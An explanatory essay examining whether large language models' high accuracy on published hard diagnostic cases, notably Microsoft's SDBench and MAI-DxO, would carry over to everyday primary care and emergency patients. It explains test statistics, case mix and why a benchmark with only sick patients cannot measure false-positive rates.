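# Do AI gains on hard medical cases carry over to everyday patients? Diagnostic accuracy and unmeasured false positives

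## Diagnosis, test errors and the question of everyday patients

Diagnostic accuracy is how well a doctor, laboratory test or computer program separates people who have a disease from people who do not, and names the disease where there is one. Researchers now measure it in large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can respond to a patient's story with questions, tests or diagnoses. Much of the best-known work uses cases that medical journals published because they were difficult or instructive. The leading systems solve most of these cases and outscore generalist doctors. However, every patient in such a collection has a disease to find, and most people who seek care do not resemble them. A high score on these cases does not show whether the same system would give a healthy person who has felt tired for three weeks reassurance, a blood test or a list of ten diseases.

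Tiredness is a good example because doctors see it so often. It is the main complaint in around one in 15 primary care consultations, according to *Underlying disease risk among patients with fatigue* (White, Zakkak and colleagues, 2024). *The differential diagnosis of tiredness* (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016) pooled the better studies of patients who saw a general practitioner (GP) about tiredness. Of these patients, 4.3% had a serious physical disease, including anaemia (2.8%) and cancer (0.6%), and 18.5% had depression. A system that diagnosed cancer in all of them would be right for about six patients in every thousand.

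### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

A diagnosis usually starts from a complaint. The doctor combines it with the patient's age, sex and medical history to form a differential diagnosis (or "differential"), a list of the conditions that could explain the complaint, weighted by how likely and how dangerous each one is. For tiredness, the list might include poor sleep, depression, anaemia, diabetes, an underactive thyroid and cancer. Questions, a physical examination and perhaps some tests then move conditions up the list or off it. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2023) describe this as an iterative process in which clinicians weigh several possibilities as information accumulates. They contrast it with producing a diagnosis, the narrower task that earlier AI research had concentrated on.

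Doctors get most of the useful information early and at low cost. Kurt Kroenke, a physician at Indiana University, reviewed the research on common symptoms in 2014 and concluded that the history and physical examination contribute more than tests and procedures do (HealthDay, 2014). His figure for the history alone is 75% of the diagnostic information, according to Relias Media's *Doing less not more about common patient complaints*.

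In a hospital, the search for a diagnosis may end with a biopsy result. In primary care it often ends with a decision to wait. Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues (2024), in *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care*, point out that GPs see many illnesses at their onset and need time to learn whether a disease will become apparent or the problem will pass. For many common symptoms, Kroenke advises explaining that they tend to improve, asking the patient to come back in four to six weeks if they have not, and ordering tests then. Stopping the search too early can miss a disease, but continuing it too long also does harm. Stadje and colleagues warn that heavy testing of patients whose only problem is tiredness will produce a considerable number of false positives and rarely help to find serious disease.

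### The four outcomes of a test

Suppose a test gives a yes or no answer on whether a patient has a certain disease, and a more trustworthy method, the reference standard, determines whether the patient really had it. Each patient then belongs in one of four cells, depending on the two results.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Test positive | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
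| Test negative | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test identifies as having it:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test correctly reports as not having it. The false-positive rate is whatever remains, 1 − specificity:

specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Prevalence is the share of the tested population that has the disease:

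prevalence = (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive results that are true, which is what a worried patient holding a positive result wants to know:

PPV = TP / (TP + FP)

Sensitivity depends only on the left-hand column of the table and specificity only on the right-hand one. PPV draws on both, so it changes with prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

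If sensitivity and specificity stay fixed while the disease becomes rarer, PPV falls because a larger share of the positive results comes from people without the disease. Tiredness can serve as a crude test for cancer. Stadje and colleagues cite a primary care study in which its PPV was 1.8%, so about 98 of every 100 tired patients did not have cancer.

If every patient in a collection of puzzles is ill, the collection can't be used to measure specificity for the question of whether a patient has any disease at all. The right-hand column is empty, so TN + FP equals zero and specificity is zero divided by zero. Adding more puzzles of the same kind will not help. Specificity for a single disease, such as lymphoma, can be calculated, because patients with other diagnoses fill the right-hand column. But those patients are seriously ill with something else, and the false-positive rate among them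 may differ from the rate among people with a cold or with nothing wrong.

### Who comes for care

How much this matters depends on the case mix, the blend of diseases, severities and healthy people in a group of patients. In ordinary clinics, the mix is mild and rather untidy. *Walk-In Appointments* (2025), a study of unscheduled family medicine visits in central Portugal, found that respiratory complaints accounted for 30.0% of visits and cough alone for 13.8%. In 38.6% of visits, the symptoms had started or worsened within the previous three days. Some visits involve no diagnostic question. Across 1,100 consultations in *Work Content of General Practitioners in Beijing, China* (2022), prescriptions for a chronic condition made up 38.9% of the reasons for visiting.

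Many patients leave without the name of a disease, though estimates of how many vary widely. In a Danish survey from 2008–09, GPs recorded only a symptom for 34.8% of patients (Rosendal, Carlsen and Rask, 2016, *Symptoms as the main problem*). Lehto and colleagues arrived at 13.5% from 503,001 diagnoses in the Finnish city of Vantaa, and a Dutch study cited in *Course of psychological symptoms and the initial management strategies in general practice* arrived at 58%. The estimates differ partly because the Danish doctors used a coding system that classes back pain and acute stress reactions as symptoms, while the Finnish doctors used one that gives each its own diagnostic code. The Finnish figure is also probably too low, since almost a tenth of visits had no code, and an unclear cause is a likely reason for not entering one.

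A patient without a diagnosis may still have a disease. The Danish GPs also recorded how they expected each problem to turn out. They expected no disease in 46.5% of the patients with only a symptom and in 18.9% of those they had given a specific diagnosis. In total, the patients expected to have no disease made up somewhat more than a quarter of everyone in the survey. The GPs made these forecasts at the end of a consultation, and nobody followed the patients to check them. Still, the forecasts come closer than the codes to identifying patients without disease, whom a collection of puzzle cases leaves out.

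Rosendal, Olde Hartman and colleagues (2017), in *"Medically unexplained" symptoms and symptom disorders in primary care*, estimate that about one in six primary care consultations involves symptoms that stay unexplained even after investigation, and that such symptoms persist or recur in 3–10% of adults who see a GP. Most of these patients come only occasionally. Firm numbers on how often symptoms clear up without treatment are harder to find, partly because people who recover have little reason to return. Elbaroumi (2026), in *Approach to Fatigue in Primary Care*, describes most fatigue cases as benign and self-limiting. Kroenke recommends that doctors tell patients that common symptoms are no cause for concern about 75% of the time.

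The evidence conflicts on whether tired patients are more likely to be ill than other patients at the same practice. In the few studies with a comparison group, Stadje and colleagues found that physical disease was as common in patients who were not tired as in those who were. White and colleagues had far more data, on 304,914 English patients aged 30 or over with new fatigue, and did find a difference. Within 12 months, 2.59% of the men with fatigue were diagnosed with cancer, against 1.16% of men who had consulted about something else. For women the figures were 1.42% and 0.90%. The larger study is the better guide on this point. Nearly two thirds of its tired patients went on to receive at least one of the 237 diagnoses on the researchers' list, which includes chest infections and insomnia as well as cancer, so "healthy" is hard to define in this group. Researchers therefore have to name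 a target, such as cancer or a need for urgent care, before they can count the patients without it and calculate a false-positive rate.

Emergency departments see sicker people, but the pattern is fairly similar. The *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, a sample survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, estimated 155.4 million emergency visits in 2022. Abdominal pain was the main reason for 8.4% of them and chest pain for 5.4%, followed by cough, shortness of breath and fever at 3.8% each. Staff admitted 11.5% of patients to the same hospital. The main diagnosis was only a symptom, a sign or an abnormal finding in 25.5% of visits, and cancers and other tumours accounted for 0.2%. These codes don't show that patients were healthy, because an emergency doctor may have ruled out the dangerous causes of a chest pain and left the rest to someone else. These are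 also the survey's last figures, since it ran from 1992 through 2022, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Comparison of Emergency Department Visit Data from NHAMCS and NHCS* (2026).

Clinics see only the people who decide to come. *Sex and gender differences in primary care help-seeking for common somatic symptoms* (2023) linked a Dutch population survey to GP records and found that, of 8,325 adults who reported a new symptom, 3.1% saw their GP about it within six weeks. Anyone can describe a symptom to an LLM without an appointment, so its users may well include many of the other 97%, and their case mix could be milder than that of any clinic.

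### From exam questions to puzzle cases

Early tests of medical LLMs relied heavily on multiple-choice questions, including those from medical licensing exams. Such questions are easy to mark, and models soon passed the exams. But multiple-choice questions poorly reflect clinical work, because the right answer is among the options and the model never has to build a differential diagnosis. McDuff and colleagues call these exams a natural starting point that fails to measure usefulness in real care. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* that standardised tests lack the nuance of real cases.

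Researchers found a harder test in the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923. Each record is the edited transcript of a clinicopathological conference (CPC), a teaching session where an expert hears a patient's history and first test results, then reasons towards a diagnosis before learning the confirmed answer. The cases tend to involve uncommon diseases or unusual presentations of common ones.

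The series is attractive for ranking diagnosticians because the answer generally rests on pathology, the laboratory examination of tissue and other samples, which gives graders a firm standard. Everyday practice seldom provides one. The 2017 paper on unexplained symptoms describes Anna, a 38-year-old office worker with months of abdominal pain, bloating, dizziness and fatigue, whose routine blood tests are normal. A gastroenterologist would diagnose irritable bowel syndrome and a psychiatrist somatic symptom disorder, while a GP might settle on neither. A benchmark built from patients like Anna would need a panel to debate the correct answer to every case. The conference cases are also hard enough that scores don't cluster near the maximum, and doctors can read the same pages as the machine, which allows a direct comparison.

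McDuff and colleagues made that comparison with 302 of the cases. They gave the text of each case, up to the expert's discussion, to an LLM adapted for medicine and to two of 20 American internists. The model's list of ten diagnoses contained the right one in 59.1% of cases. The doctors scored 33.6% unaided, 44.4% when they could use internet search and other ordinary references, and 51.7% when they could consult the model. Later systems have scored much higher, including MAI-DxO, which Microsoft tested on SDBench, its own set of 304 conference cases.

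The instructions in the 2023 experiment matter more today than the scores. The researchers told the model that the case was complicated and asked it for at least ten possible diagnoses, while the doctors had to offer at least three. A list counted as a success if it contained one match, even alongside nine wrong entries. Specialists separately rated how appropriate each list was, so wrong suggestions could still lower that rating. But "nothing serious, come back if it lasts" was never the correct answer, and neither the model nor the doctors had a way to give it.

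### Two separate questions

It is unclear whether a system that recognises a rare lymphoma from a thousand words of careful clinical prose would do as well with everyday patients who describe a strained back, a urinary infection or early depression in two vague sentences. Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues reported an early reason for doubt. Across 75 conference cases, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were no better at listing common diseases than rare ones, and did better on diseases with more published articles about them. This is weak evidence about ordinary illness, because common diseases get into that series by presenting unusually, and both models are long out of date.

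The other question is how often a system reports a disease, or a need for urgent care, in someone who has neither. Good results on the first question would not answer it. Researchers could test a system on a thousand patients with colds, migraines and sprains, find that it identifies nearly every condition correctly, and still not know how often it reports a disease in healthy people. A program that reported a disease in everyone would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, but a test set of only sick people would not reveal the false positives.

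## How Microsoft's benchmark of hard cases works and what it leaves out

Microsoft's best-known evidence that AI can outdo doctors at diagnosis comes from a test set in which every patient is ill. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes this test set, the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which a Microsoft team built from 304 conference cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The team took the cases consecutively instead of choosing ones that suited its software, but the journal had already selected them for difficulty and teaching value. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn with a biologically active teratoma, a kind of tumour.

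In the 2023 experiment by McDuff and colleagues, doctors and the model received the full text of each case at once. Nori and colleagues object that this assumes perfect information, because someone has already decided which questions to ask and which tests to run. Presenting cases this way can also hide bad habits, such as settling on a diagnosis too soon or ordering tests indiscriminately. SDBench therefore gives the agent (the doctor or program being tested) very little information at first, and the agent has to ask for the rest.

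### One case from start to finish

In one case, a 29-year-old woman was admitted to hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs had not helped. The agent starts with only this information and can then do three things. It can ask free-text questions about her history or physical examination, such as whether she has travelled recently. It can order specific tests by name, so "complete blood count" is acceptable but "blood work" is too vague. Or it can give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

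A separate language model called the Gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini) answers the requests. It has access to the complete published case, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It supplies test results, examination findings and short pieces of history only when the agent asks for them, without interpreting them or adding hints. It reveals a finding that would settle the diagnosis on its own only if the agent requests the exact test that produces it. In the sample run for this patient, the agent moves from broad questions to narrower ones and comes to suspect a cancer. It then orders imaging, a biopsy and specialist laboratory studies before giving a diagnosis.

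No published case contains the result of every test that an agent might order. In early pilot studies, the Gatekeeper answered requests for missing results with "Not Available". This showed the agents that they had departed from the original case's workup, and it discouraged other reasonable lines of thought. The team changed the rule, and the Gatekeeper now makes up a realistic result that fits the rest of the case, without indicating that it is invented. To check whether the Gatekeeper's answers gave away the diagnosis, a panel of physicians read 508 of them, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but decided after discussion that none had given it away.

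### Scoring the answer and the bill

SDBench scores the agent's answer with another language model, the Judge, which runs on OpenAI's o3. The Judge compares the answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale that physicians wrote. A simple text match could reject a correct answer because doctors can describe the same illness in different words. One might write "bacterial endocarditis" (an infection of the heart's inner lining) while another also names the bacterium, and both would treat the patient the same way.

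| Score | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| 5 | The published diagnosis or a more specific version of it, with nothing unrelated or incorrect added |
| 4 | The core disease is right, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong; treatment would hardly change |
| 3 | The general category is right, but with a major error in cause, site or type; or a correct diagnosis comes with an unrelated one |
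| 2 | The answer shares only superficial features with the truth and would misdirect the investigation |
| 1 | There is no meaningful overlap, and acting on the answer would probably lead to harmful care |

A diagnosis that scores 4 or 5 counts as correct, and accuracy is the percentage of cases diagnosed correctly. To check the Judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians independently graded 56 diagnoses from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO, the company's diagnostic system, and 56 from human doctors. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. The physicians and the Judge disagreed on only five diagnoses, and in four of those the physicians thought the Judge was too strict. The automatic grading is therefore unlikely to have inflated the scores by much, though graders from outside the company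 would have made the check more convincing.

SDBench also estimates the cost of an agent's questions and tests. Consecutive questions count as one $300 doctor's visit, which ends when the agent orders a test. To price a test, software translates the order into the billing codes that American hospitals use and looks up the price in a large US health system's 2023 list. This works for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates the rest. Nori and colleagues treat the totals as rough approximations of real costs, meant mainly for comparing agents and discouraging them from ordering every scan available.

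### MAI-DxO: one model in five roles

Any capable language model can take the benchmark with a short prompt that explains how to ask questions and order tests. MAI-DxO (the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator) adds a layer of instructions and software to the model. In this system, a single model plays five roles. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's announcement of the system, describes it as a virtual panel of physicians with different approaches to diagnosis.

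Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely conditions and revises their probabilities after each new finding. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests per round that would best separate those conditions. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points to evidence that doesn't fit and proposes tests that could prove it wrong. Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would add little. Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent. After a structured debate, the panel agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if certain enough, commit to a diagnosis. None of the five has the specific job of considering whether the patient is ill at all, which is understandable given the cases its makers tested the system on.

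The team evaluated five variants, which differ in how much information they may buy:

- Instant Answer diagnoses from the opening summary alone.
- Question Only may ask questions but cannot order tests, so it costs one visit.
- Budgeted keeps a running total against a spending limit and can cancel tests after seeing their estimated price.
- Unconstrained Budget uses the full panel with no limit and no cost tracking.
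- Ensemble runs several unconstrained panels independently, and a further panel chooses the final diagnosis from their answers. Its bill covers the tests from all the runs, with duplicates counted once.

The panel helped in the case of a patient who had swallowed hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. With only the short prompt, o3 pursued a diagnosis of antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a toxic exposure inside the hospital in the first round. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test for toxic alcohols confirmed the answer, for a total of $795.

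### The 2025 results

For the human comparison, the team recruited 21 doctors practising in the United States or the United Kingdom. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and their median experience was 12 years. They typed their questions and orders into a chat window connected to the same Gatekeeper, with no limit on time or tests. Together they produced 764 diagnoses, averaging 11.8 minutes, 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case.

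| Agent | Accuracy | Average cost per case | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 generalist doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 | 56 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 | 304 |
| o3, short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | 304 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 | 304 |

The most accurate doctor scored 41%, lower than GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the preprint came out. With a limited budget, MAI-DxO was about four times as accurate as the average doctor and cost somewhat less.

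The table compares scores on different sets of cases. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent ones, from 2024 and 2025, which the team had held back while it developed MAI-DxO. The programs' scores cover all 304. The programs tended to do better on the 56 recent cases than on the full set, so the mismatch does not favour the AI. Most of the recent cases also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised those answers from the journal. This protection weakens with each generation of models, because a model with training data from 2026 could have seen discussions of every case in the 2025 set.

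Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO's panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, with the largest gains for the weaker models. For o3, the improvement from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, and only the ensemble produced a significant gain. Most of the AI's lead over the doctors was therefore present before Microsoft added the panel. The panel did clearly save money with o3, as the version without a budget cost about 40% less per case than o3 alone.

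### How fair the comparison with doctors is

The doctors in the preprint worked without search engines, language models or other online sources of medical information. Nori and colleagues reasonably explain that the original cases are online, so a search on the patient's unusual features might have brought up the answer. But a doctor with a baffling patient would normally look things up, so the doctors' score of 19.9% understates what generalists can do.

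The later version of the study, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, gives a sense of how much references help doctors. On the difficult cases, MAI-DxO scored 83%, while doctors scored 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The gap between the best version of MAI-DxO and the doctors narrowed from about 66 points in the preprint to 47 in *Science* when doctors had references. References account for 14 points of that change, and small changes in the other scores account for the rest. A cost-optimised version of MAI-DxO scored 81% at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems.

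*微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the *Science* version, attributes the best results to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and much of the progress to better underlying models, with Microsoft's panel amplifying the gains. This agrees with the preprint, where the panel helped o3 mainly by keeping costs down.

A harder objection is that specialists or teams usually handle cases like these, and neither version of the study included them in the comparison. WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) makes the same point and adds that everything took place in a simulation. Nori and colleagues give the example of a complicated cancer, where a primary care doctor would form some first ideas and send the patient to an oncologist, who would then run the advanced tests. The preprint also leaves open whether a system with both a generalist's breadth and a specialist's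 depth should be compared with one physician or with all the physicians in a hospital.

In SDBench, doctors and AIs can only ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis, so a generalist gets no credit for a good referral. They cannot send the woman with the bleeding throat to an ear, nose and throat surgeon, or ask a patient to come back in four weeks, which is often the right decision in primary care. The scores are good evidence that the AI identifies the disease in a difficult case more often than a generalist working alone, but weaker evidence about which would manage the patient better, since much of a generalist's skill lies in choices that aren't available in SDBench.

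Habits from everyday practice may also lower the doctors' scores. A GP who sees tired patients all week learns to consider common explanations first, and is usually right to. The same habit loses points in SDBench, a collection of published puzzles in which a large share of the diagnoses are rare. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* alludes to this with the old medical joke that teaches students to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats.

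### The patients who are not there

In the preprint's limitations section, Nori and colleagues write that the cases do not match those of a real clinic and that none of the patients is healthy or has a benign syndrome. They therefore do not know whether the gains carry over to everyday conditions, and they "could not measure false positive rates". They recommend testing MAI-DxO in ordinary clinical settings, where diseases occur at their usual frequency.

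All 304 patients in SDBench have a disease, so the denominator of specificity is zero and it cannot be calculated. Positive predictive value, TP / (TP + FP), is also uninformative because no false positives are possible. It equals 100% for any agent that reports at least one disease, including one that reports a disease in everybody. SDBench therefore cannot distinguish a doctor with excellent judgement about who is well from a program with none.

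SDBench does contain a narrower kind of false positive. At 85.5% accuracy, the ensemble gave answers that were not scored as correct in about 44 of the 304 cases. Some of these answers were partly right, but others named a disease that the patient did not have. Researchers could count these errors, but the count would not show the rate among healthier people. That rate might be lower, because healthier people have fewer alarming findings, or higher, because a system that assumes there is a disease keeps looking until it finds one.

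### The emergency cases in the *Science* version

The *Science* version added patients more typical of ordinary hospital practice. According to 凤凰网, they represent common presentations in American emergency departments and come from the MIMIC-IV-ED database. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) covers about 425,000 emergency stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2019, with vital signs, triage information and medication records. Microsoft plans a prospective study with patients at the same hospital.

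EconoTimes reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on the emergency set and the doctors scored 47%. That made the system 1.7 times as accurate as the doctors, compared with 2.3 times on the conference cases. This result is the best evidence in either version that the advantage extends beyond published puzzles. The doctors scored 11 points higher than they had on the conference cases when allowed references, as expected if the emergency cases were easier or more familiar. MAI-DxO scored three points lower. One possible reason is that hospital records have less definite answers than cases that end with a pathologist's report, which would limit anyone's score.

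A score of 47% is still low for common presentations, since working emergency doctors presumably do not misjudge half of their patients. Either the cases were harder than that description suggests, or the format lowers doctors' scores. Doctors taking the test cannot see or examine anyone, and they must name a specific disease where a real emergency doctor might write "chest pain, heart attack excluded" and arrange a follow-up.

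How the team chose its cases from such a large database therefore matters. On the project page for the *Science* version of *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues say that the cases come from de-identified hospital records and are "closer in form to discharge summaries", but they don't explain how they selected them. Hospitals typically write a discharge summary when a patient leaves after a stay on a ward. If the cases came from such documents, the set would leave out the people whom emergency staff examined and sent home, who are the majority of emergency patients. In the national survey for 2022, staff admitted 11.5% of emergency patients to the same hospital.

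Neither the project page nor the news coverage mentions healthy, benign or discharged patients in the emergency set, and neither gives a specificity or a false-positive rate. Both are short accounts, so the full article may include these figures. Even if the set did include healthy people, the false-positive rate could not be calculated from the published accuracy score alone. Suppose that 30 of every 100 patients had nothing wrong beyond a symptom that passed. With an accuracy of 80%, the system would have made 20 errors. Its false-positive rate could then be anywhere from 0%, if all 20 errors were among the sick patients, to 67%, if all 20 were among the healthy ones.

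Using emergency records may also mean relying more on synthetic results from the Gatekeeper. A conference case runs to several pages and describes a long investigation. An emergency record contains only the tests that staff thought worth doing for that patient, so an agent that orders different tests would probably receive synthetic results more often. Nori and colleagues confirm on the project page that the Gatekeeper still returns a realistic synthetic result when the case has no real one.

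### Whether an extra test can ever mislead

In a real clinic, every additional test brings some risk of a false alarm. Assume, for illustration, that each test wrongly comes back abnormal in 5% of patients who do not have the condition it looks for, and that these errors are independent of each other. The chance of at least one false alarm among *n* tests is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For seven tests, roughly the number the doctors ordered per case, the chance of at least one false alarm is 30%. For 20 tests, it is 64%. A false alarm may lead to a scan, the scan to a biopsy, and the biopsy to a complication or weeks of worry.

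The invented results in SDBench probably leave out false positives. The Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis and returns what the test would likely have shown. When an agent orders a test for a disease the patient does not have, the likely result is normal. A test with a specificity of 95% would give about five abnormal results in 100 such patients, but a program that returns the most likely result each time would give none, even though each result looks realistic on its own.

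This reasoning applies only to the invented results. The recorded results come from real patients and can include misleading findings, which are part of what makes the conference cases difficult. A language model may also occasionally add an odd abnormality to an invented result, but the preprint doesn't report how often. The physicians who reviewed the 508 answers checked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations, and decisive results that came too early, so they would have passed an answer that was too clean.

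Extra testing in SDBench therefore costs money but is unlikely to mislead the agent, which may help explain why agents that spent more generally scored better. Models with the short prompt scored 30–50% with minimal testing and 70–79% when they spent $4,000 to $7,900 per case. The doctors' scores followed the same pattern, but less strongly. More testing probably does improve diagnosis for patients with rare diseases, since someone has to order the test that finds the disease. But most patients who see a GP about tiredness have no serious physical disease, so the same amount of testing would produce many more false alarms for each disease found.

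The bill captures only part of this harm because it includes the price of each test and visit but not pain, risk, delay or anxiety. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical system would have to consider invasiveness, discomfort and waiting times. The bill would include the cost of following up a false alarm only if the Gatekeeper produced one. The designers had good reason to invent results, because "Not Available" responses had been influencing the agents. They could have drawn each invented result at random according to the test's known error rate, but they would then have needed an error rate for every test an agent might name.

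### What the Judge penalises

The Judge's scoring somewhat discourages agents from reporting too many diseases. If a patient has lymphoma and the agent answers "lymphoma and tuberculosis", the unrelated addition lowers the score to 3, and the case counts as wrong. This is much stricter than the 2023 experiment, which counted a list of ten diagnoses as a success if one of them matched.

However, the penalty applies only to the final answer. An agent can suspect cancer in every patient, order a scan and a biopsy, and still receive full marks if it drops the idea before giving its final diagnosis. In a clinic, the patient would have gone through the biopsy. The cut-off at 4 also means that mistaking a harmless swelling for cancer counts as one wrong case, the same as the reverse, although the two errors harm patients in quite different ways.

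The penalty's main limitation is that it covers diagnosing a second disease in someone who already has one, but not diagnosing a disease in someone who has none. To maximize accuracy, an agent should answer "no disease" whenever that is more probable than its best specific guess. That answer would often be right in an ordinary clinic, but it is never right in SDBench, so an agent does best by always naming a disease, however weak the evidence for it. The short prompt for the plain models also encourages this by telling them to gather enough information "to reach a diagnosis". Microsoft's team developed MAI-DxO with access to the 248 cases outside the held-out set, and telling the patient that nothing was wrong would not have earned a point in any of them.

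## Why accuracy on selected hard cases may not carry over

Sets of published diagnostic puzzles leave out healthy people, and they differ from everyday practice in other ways too. The patients are sicker, their case histories have been edited, doctors find the cases unusually hard, and a model's training data may include them. Any of these differences could make a benchmark score a poor guide to performance in a clinic, although some may favour the AI there.

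### A different mix of patients

Ransohoff and Feinstein warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a diagnostic test can look better than it is when researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. One of their examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some cancers release. The test looked very promising at first but later disappointed. When a test's sensitivity or specificity changes with the mix of patients, researchers now call this a spectrum effect.

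Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, say the effect arises because many diseases are a matter of degree and all tests make errors. Suppose diabetes is defined as a fasting blood glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more. A measurement error of 0.3 won't change the diagnosis of someone whose true level is 5 or 12, but it can cause a misdiagnosis in someone at 6.9. A test therefore makes more mistakes in a group with many borderline patients.

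In their worked example, an imaginary GP is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms. One study compared 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from its orthopaedic clinic, and found that the test had a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. A second study, in the general population, found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of the GP's patients have a bacterial infection, the test's PPV would be 78% based on the first study and 50% based on the second. Adjusting the first study's results for prevalence would not have shown the GP this difference, because sensitivity and specificity changed too.

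Conference cases mostly involve severe disease. By the time a patient with lymphoma appears in a medical journal, they usually have swollen lymph nodes, abnormal scans and a biopsy. A GP may have seen the same patient months earlier with only tiredness and slight weight loss, which are hard to tell apart from the effects of overwork. A system that recognises the late form may not recognise the early one.

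The spectrum effect could lower the false-positive rate in everyday patients. When Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated a population that shifts towards the healthy end, sensitivity fell but specificity rose, because more of the people without the disease were far from the borderline. An AI might likewise raise fewer false alarms among people with colds than among very sick inpatients. But the simulation assumes a test with a fixed cut-off, which a language model answering in free text doesn't have.

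Even if accuracy stayed the same for each type of patient, overall accuracy would change with the mix of patients. The figures in this table are invented.

| Type of patient | AI accuracy | Doctor accuracy | Share of puzzle set | Share of clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease or unusual presentation | 80% | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| Common disease, typical presentation | 90% | 80% | 10% | 65% |
| No disease | *x* | 90% | 0% | 30% |

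The overall score is the average accuracy across patient groups, weighted by each group's share of patients. In the puzzle set, the AI scores 81% and the doctor 26%. In the clinic, the doctor scores 80% and the AI scores 62.5% + 0.3*x*, where *x* is the percentage of healthy patients the AI correctly clears. If it clears 90% of them, it scores 89.5% and leads by 9.5 points. If it clears only half, it scores 77.5% and the doctor is ahead. The AI's puzzle score is 81% in both cases because the puzzle set includes no healthy patients. Reweighting can't correct for a group that a benchmark leaves out, only for groups that it underrepresents.

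### A guaranteed answer

A GP who sees a student with a racing heart in the weeks before an exam might listen to her chest, record an ECG and reassure her. If the same student appeared in a published diagnostic puzzle, the solver should keep looking for a rare cause, such as an adrenal tumour, because the editors would not have published an ordinary case of anxiety.

Researchers can alter exam questions to test how models respond when the original correct answer is missing. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. All six models did worse on the altered versions, although the medical facts in the questions had not changed.

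| Model | Original questions | Correct option replaced | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

In the published example, the researchers removed the correct option, "Reassurance", which made "None of the other answers" the right choice. Any other answer would mean doing something else to a patient who only needed reassurance.

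Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The drop could also reflect a test-taking habit, since exam writers nearly always include the right answer among the choices. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops, which gave some reason to hope that the problem would fade as models improved.

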